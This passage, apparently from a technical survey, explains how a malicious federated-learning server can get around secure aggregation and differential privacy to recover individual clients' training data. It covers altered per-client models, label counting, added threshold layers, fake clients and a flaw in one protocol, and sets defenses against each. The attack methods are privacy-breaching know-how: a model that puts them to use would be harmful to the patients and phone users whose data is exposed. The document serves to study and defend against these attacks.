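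Google's earlier system combined secure aggregation, and later Willow, with noise added by the phones. In the new system, each phone uploads its training data once, in encrypted form, and a publicly listed program trains the model and adds the noise inside trusted hardware. The system no longer relies on masks or the phones' noise. Outsiders can now check the privacy guarantee, but a break in the hardware could now expose the training data itself.

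Noise distorts results much more in small groups. The amount needed to hide one client does not depend on how many others there are, so averaging over 6,500 phones dilutes it 650 times as much as averaging over ten hospitals. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy least in large phone systems, where disaggregation is already impractical, and most in the small groups that disaggregation threatens. Faes and colleagues could not recover their gene patterns at any meaningful privacy budget, and estimate that doing so would take at least 1,000 patients. Noise also might not stop the patterns from revealing ancestry, because that leak comes from a correlation across many patients and differential privacy limits only what each patient contributes.

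Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026), in *FPLIER*, try another approach for small medical groups, also looking for patterns in gene activity. They find that membership inference depends on the rank of the training data, the number of independent directions in which it varies. When there are fewer samples than genes, the model can fit the directions in its own samples better than those in new ones, and an attacker can detect the difference. The hospitals can close this gap by using fewer genes or adding public data. One test setting combined three private kidney-cancer collections of 618, 323 and 91 samples with 10,316 public samples. As the data approached full rank, the attacks performed close to random guessing, without any added noise. Unlike differential privacy, this approach gives no guarantee against untested attacks.

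## When the server is malicious

A malicious server can extract one client's update from a secure sum of any size without breaking the cryptography, because it sends clients the models they use to compute their updates. Bonawitz and colleagues' proof covers malicious servers, but only for the aggregation step, not for how clients compute their updates.

### Different models for different clients

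*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes the simplest attack. The server sends the real model to one target and an altered model to everyone else. In the altered model, a layer of ReLU units outputs zero for every input, so the resulting gradient is zero except in the biases of the last layer, a tiny part of the model that the server can ignore.

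In the three-client example, the updates were 3, 5 and 9. If clients 1 and 2 receive the altered model, their updates are both 0 instead of 3 and 5. The masks cancel as usual, and the server gets a total of 9, which is client 3's update. If clients take several local steps and return weights instead, clients 1 and 2 return the altered weights unchanged. The server knows those weights, so it can subtract both copies from the total to get client 3's weights.

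The attack works equally well with any number of clients, because every update except the target's is zero. Honest-but-curious attacks on a sum get weaker as clients join. The server needs one round per target and can train honestly in between. It still has to invert the update it recovers, which is an ordinary client update, so Valadi and colleagues' doubts about image models still apply. But the server can also alter the target's model to make inversion easier.

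The other clients can notice this attack because honest training almost never produces a gradient of zeros, but the target can't, since its own model and gradient look normal. If every client that sees a zero gradient quits before sending its update, too few clients remain to reach the threshold, and the server gets no sum.

Pasquini and colleagues describe a less conspicuous version. The server sends the other clients a well-trained model, which produces small gradients, and sends the target an untrained one, which produces large gradients. The sum is then a noisy copy of the target's update.

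### Testing for one photograph

Pasquini and colleagues also show how a server can find out whether one client's batch contains a particular photograph, while leaving nearly all of the sum intact.

1. The server trains part of the model so that one chosen unit activates for that photograph and for as few others as possible. It uses images of its own as counterexamples.
2. It sends this model to the target. Everyone else gets a version in which that unit never activates.
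3. When the sum arrives, the server looks at the two parameters that control the unit. The other clients contributed zero there, so a nonzero value means that the target had the photograph, or one very like it.

In tests on a small image network, the unit always responded when the photograph was in the batch. All the errors were false alarms caused by similar images, which become more likely as batches grow. Accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst setting. The server's images did not have to come from the same dataset as the clients'.

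The two parameters make up about 0.0007% of the network. Honest updates also contain many zeros, especially late in training, so a client can't recognise this attack by looking for zeros. A malicious server needs one round to answer the kind of question that took Kerkouche and colleagues' honest-but-curious server about 100 rounds, and it is wrong less often.

### Labels from client-specific models

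In *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the server sends each client a different model and recovers every client's labels from one sum. It alters a layer to output a constant regardless of the client's data. The final layer then receives the same input for every example, and the server knows that input because it chose the constant. The client's labels still affect the gradient through the loss.

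Suppose two hospitals have ten patients each, and the altered models give every patient a 50% probability of disease. The final layer receives a single number, 1 at hospital A and 3 at hospital B. Two of A's patients and seven of B's have the disease. The bias gradient is the average of p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 otherwise. This is 0.5 − 0.2 for A and 0.5 − 0.7 for B. The weight gradient is the bias gradient times the layer's input.

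| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias gradient | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight gradient | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The server sees only the last column. If a and b are the two bias gradients, it knows that

a + b = 0.1 and a + 3b = −0.3

This gives b = −0.2 and a = 0.3, so hospital A has 10 · (0.5 − 0.3) = 2 patients with the disease and hospital B has 10 · (0.5 + 0.2) = 7.

Each input to the final layer supplies one more equation, so the attack can separate at most m + 1 clients when that layer has m inputs. With five clients and 1,024 images per client, it recovered exactly how many examples of each class each client had on five image datasets. Small amounts of noise did not stop it. The attack does not reveal which example has which label, and it works only if each client takes a single gradient step.

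Wang and colleagues consider their attack hard to detect because it changes only 128 parameters. The resulting gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with honest ones, compared with 0.06 or less when a server zeroes the gradients. But a client could also check for tampering by running a few of its own examples through the model, and it would see that they all get the same prediction.

### One altered model for everyone

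A server can also send every client the same altered model, designed to separate examples instead of clients. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding a fully connected layer whose units all measure the same quantity, such as the brightness of an image, but activate at different thresholds.

For the patients aged 52 and 32 at separate clinics, the units could measure age, with one activating above 30 and the next above 40. The server sets the following layer so that each patient has the same influence on both units.

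| | Age | Blood pressure | Cigarettes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit for ages above 30 (both patients) | 26.88 | 92.8 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Unit for ages above 40 (older patient only) | 16.64 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 10.24 | 48 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Difference divided by its bias entry | 32 | 150 | 0 | |

The last row is the younger patient's record, and dividing the second row by its bias entry gives the older patient's record. When secure aggregation summed these two clinics' ordinary gradients, the server could recover only a record for a 42-year-old patient who does not exist.

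If two examples fall between neighbouring thresholds, the server gets a blend. Fowl and colleagues show a batch of 64 small photographs reconstructed with 300 such intervals, with grey images where several shared one. If the photographs fell into the intervals evenly at random, each would be alone with probability

(1 − 1/300)⁶³ ≈ 81%

To spread them evenly, the server has to know roughly how brightness varies in the clients' data.

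Secure aggregation makes this attack harder only by adding more examples. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about four units per example as the best ratio. At that ratio, a sum over 1,000 phones with 20 photographs each would need 80,000 units. For full-size colour photographs with about 150,000 input values each, the added layer would have 12 billion weights, far too many to send to a phone unnoticed. A sum over four hospitals with 32 images each would need only 512 units.

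An attack called LOKI avoids this growth by combining the added layer with client-specific filters that keep the clients' gradients from mixing, so it again needs different models for different clients. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an early version of LOKI altered or added 24% of the parameters in one network and 44% in another, so a client that knew the intended architecture could easily notice the changes.

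Gong and colleagues' own attack uses a fully connected layer that the network already has, usually near the end, so the server doesn't need to change the architecture. The server adjusts the layer's thresholds to separate the examples, which gives it the intermediate values that reached the layer. It then reconstructs the input by searching for the most compressible one that fits those values, which works because photographs, sound and text all compress well. Gong and colleagues report that the attack remained effective with secure aggregation in place.

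### Moving the thresholds between rounds

In *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025), the server uses several rounds to find thresholds that isolate every example. In the first round, it spaces the thresholds evenly. If two neighbouring units return the same result, no example lies between their thresholds, and the server stops searching there. In the next round, it places new thresholds in the remaining intervals. The server needs to know only the range of the data, not its distribution.

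They tested this on a single client with 4,096 records of phone motion data and a layer of 1,000 units.

| Rounds | Records recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 31.9% |
| 10 | 70.9% |
| 30 | 99.1% |
| 50 | 99.98% |

An earlier attack, trap weights, recovered 2.2% of the records in 50 rounds. The server sets random weights so that each unit responds to very few examples, and some may respond to only one. This can recover an example only if a single hyperplane separates it from all the others. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring units avoids this limit.

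Diana and colleagues argue that secure aggregation would not stop their attack, because the server would still get the average gradient over everyone's data and could recover the records from it, though it might not learn which client each record came from. They did not test this, but their argument is consistent with the finding that a sum of single-step updates is equivalent to a large batch.

The argument depends on comparing rounds that cover the same data, so every client has to use all of its data in every round. If a client with several hundred records misses a round, the gradients change for reasons unrelated to the thresholds. A fixed group of hospitals could meet this condition for 50 rounds, but phones that each join only a few rounds could not.

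The 2025 attack also can't distinguish an interval containing one record from one containing several that are close together, so it may return a blend without warning. In *No More Guessing*, Diana and colleagues add an algebraic test that certifies when an interval contains exactly one record. The test matters most for tables of numbers, because the nonexistent 42-year-old looks like any other patient, while people can usually see that a reconstructed photograph is a blend. Their attack can also recover the value the model was supposed to predict for each record.

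### Fake clients and chosen groups

In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), the server chooses which clients take part in each round. It puts the target in a round with fake clients that it runs, then subtracts the fake clients' updates from the sum to get the target's. Bonawitz and colleagues' proof covers collusion only up to a limit, which a server that picks all the participants can exceed.

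Fake clients also weaken distributed noise, because they can leave out their shares of it. When a server zeroes the updates of real clients, those clients still add their noise, so the sum contains the full amount. With fake clients, the target's own share may be the only noise left.

Boenisch and colleagues combined fake clients with trap weights in rounds of 50 participants, with 20 images per real client. They counted how many of the target's images the server could separate from the rest.

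| Real clients, including the target | Target's images isolated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first case instead of 87%. Either way, the server does not have to replace everyone, since with 30 fake clients it still isolated a quarter of the images.

The isolated images are noisy, but the server can reduce the noise by averaging copies of the same image. With trap weights, the same image can appear in the gradients of up to 70 of the 1,000 units, and averaging works because the noise differs from unit to unit. The server does not know in advance which copies belong together, so it groups them by similarity.

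A malicious server can also get around the limit on the length of an update, because the limit applies to a whole layer. If 1,000 units share a limit of 1 equally, each gets a gradient of length 0.03. If the server arranges the next layer so that only ten units have sizeable gradients, each can have a length of 0.32, while the noise per entry stays the same.

The main image tests used weak noise. Its total standard deviation was 0.1 times the length limit, so each of 100 clients added about 0.01 times the limit. Google's recent keyboard figures imply a total of 5.16 times the limit. Divided among 6,500 phones, that would be 0.064 times the limit per phone, six times as much as each client added in the tests. Reconstructions would probably be much worse at that level, but a single phone's share would still provide far less protection than the intended guarantee.

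Operators can add fake clients to a real system. Google researchers added 189 of them to Gboard's live training for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that two or three colluding employees might be able to do the same, since companies often require that many people to approve a code change.

The attack depends on the server controlling which clients join each round, as well as having fake clients. If 1% of the pool is fake and selection is truly random, rounds of 50 clients include one fake client every two rounds on average. A server that chooses the clients itself can put 49 fake ones in the same round.

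Control over client selection also makes disaggregation easier when every client is real. A malicious server can send the same model repeatedly to keep each client's updates similar, choose groups that differ by one client, and subtract the sums to estimate that client's update. The estimate is less accurate if clients train on a different batch each time.

### A flaw in one protocol

All these attacks work even if the masking is perfect. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, instead criticise one protocol, MicroSecAgg, originally called MicroFedML. Its clients set up their masks once and reuse them to save communication. Suppose a client's mask is 40 and its updates in two rounds are 3 and 1. The masked values are 43 and 41, so anyone who obtains both knows that the update fell by 2.

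The fix is to compute a new mask each round from the same secret and the round number, as other protocols do. This fix would not help against a server that alters models.

It is also doubtful that the attack works as described. Clients in MicroSecAgg send a public value raised to the powers 43 and 41, not the numbers themselves, and the public value changes each round. The server can undo this operation for the final total because the total is small. The masked values are huge random numbers, and the protocol's security depends on nobody being able to feasibly undo the operation for them. Zhang and colleagues simply assume that the attacker can, and they report no experiments.

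### Making sure everyone has the same model

Clients can check several things before they contribute, but each check stops only some of the attacks.

| Attack | If all clients must have the same model | If the architecture is fixed | If every client is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the other clients' updates | Fails | Works | Works |
| Testing for one photograph | Shows only that some client has it | Works | Works |
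| Counting labels | Gives only the total for all clients | Works | Works |
| Adding a layer | Works | Fails | Works |
| Moving thresholds between rounds | Works | Works if the first layer is fully connected | Works |
| Fake clients | Works | Works | Fails |

Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to enforce the first condition. In one, each client signs a short fingerprint of the model it received, and the server forwards the signatures to the other clients. Any client that sees a different fingerprint quits. This adds a round of messages, though the clients can sometimes combine it with the key exchange.

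The other way needs no extra messages, because the clients compute their masks from both their shared seed and the model they received. Suppose clients 1 and 2 have the altered model and client 3 has the real one. Clients 1 and 2 still compute the same mask for their pair, and it cancels. Client 1 adds a mask of 71 for its pair with client 3, but client 3 computes its side from a different model and subtracts 12. Client 2 adds 18, and client 3 subtracts 93. The three updates, 0, 0 and 9, add up to 9, but the server gets

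9 + (71 − 12) + (18 − 93) = −7

which becomes 93 modulo 100. The leftover masks look random to the server, so it can't recover the 9.

Both methods require a trusted directory of keys. Neither helps against fake clients, which can sign any fingerprint and use any model the server chooses. The methods also don't suit systems in which clients have different models by design, such as asynchronous training, where the server combines updates that clients computed from older and newer versions of the model.

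Some systems let weaker devices train only part of the model. *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) presents two attacks on such systems with secure aggregation in place. One targets schemes in which clients train the same part of the model, and the other targets schemes in which the parts change every round. On handwritten digits and small photographs, a malicious server could reconstruct batches of up to 20 images almost perfectly.

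Letting clients train models of different sizes also shrinks the group that hides each client's update. If 100 clients take part but only three train the largest version, the sum for the weights found only in that version covers just those three. A signed fingerprint of the full model would show that all the parts came from the same source, but it would not make the group larger.

### Checking the model itself

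When the server sends every client the same malicious model, comparing copies won't expose it, so clients would have to examine the model itself. The architecture is the easiest part to check. If the parties agree on it beforehand, client software can reject an added layer. This check stops Fowl and colleagues' attack but not Gong and colleagues', which uses the existing layers.

Tampering with the weights is much harder to detect. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that no foolproof method exists under ordinary federated learning. A client cannot see the other clients' data and receives the model only in the rounds it joins, so it can't work out what honest training should have produced.

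Client software can still look for signs of known attacks, such as a gradient of zeros, a model that gives every input the same prediction, or a layer whose units have identical weights and different thresholds. But an attacker who knows the tests can design a malicious model that passes them. *No More Guessing* (Diana et al.) describes attacks in which the server trains the altered model to conceal that it amplifies one example's gradient, and uses a secret decoder to extract the example.

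Boenisch and colleagues suggest publishing every version of the model in a record the server can't change. Clients could then confirm they have the published version, and experts could examine it for as long as they like. Outsiders would also see the intermediate models, but hundreds or thousands of clients receive those anyway.

### Verified clients and local noise

To keep out fake clients, someone has to confirm that each participant is genuine. If the server runs registration, it can register its own fake clients, so an independent body would have to run registration instead. Even then, the server's operator could buy real phones and enrol them.

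Making clients prove that they computed their updates correctly does not help, because a fake client can compute a correct update from data the server knows, and the server can then subtract that update from the sum. The server can also subtract the fake client's noise, because it knows that too.

Clients could also decide at random when to take part, so that the server can't assemble a group around one target. Boenisch and colleagues cited several such designs but knew of no prominent system that used one.

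If each client limits the length of its update and then adds the full amount of noise, without relying on the server or other clients, the privacy guarantee holds for any model the server sends, including ones nobody has thought to check for, and regardless of who else takes part. The drawback is lower accuracy, as always with local differential privacy.

The clients could in principle avoid this loss by using a cryptographic protocol to generate the noise together without any of them knowing it. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no such protocol for gradients and expected that one would require too much communication.

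Local noise also works only if the client software adds it. The company that runs the server usually writes that software too, and users can rarely inspect it. Boenisch and colleagues therefore recommend making the client software open source.

### Servers that clients can verify

Daly and colleagues describe a keyboard system in which a published program trains the model inside trusted hardware. This removes the step that most of these attacks exploit, because phones no longer compute updates. The operator can't send one phone a special model, and fake phones can't withhold noise, because phones don't add it. Even if all the other data came from fake phones, the differential privacy guarantee would still hold for the one real phone, because it allows for an attacker who knows everyone else's data.

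In return, users have to trust the hardware and the published program. Boenisch and colleagues warn that such hardware is prone to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use. A mistake in the program would affect every user, although outsiders might find it because the program is public. Verification protects users only if someone competent reads the program and checks that the hardware is running that version.

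A system that keeps the data on the clients can use trusted hardware more narrowly, to update the shared model and sign it. Clients would then know that the model came from the agreed training program and not from an attacker. This would be the most direct defense against a malicious model sent to every client, but the server could still group a target with fake clients.
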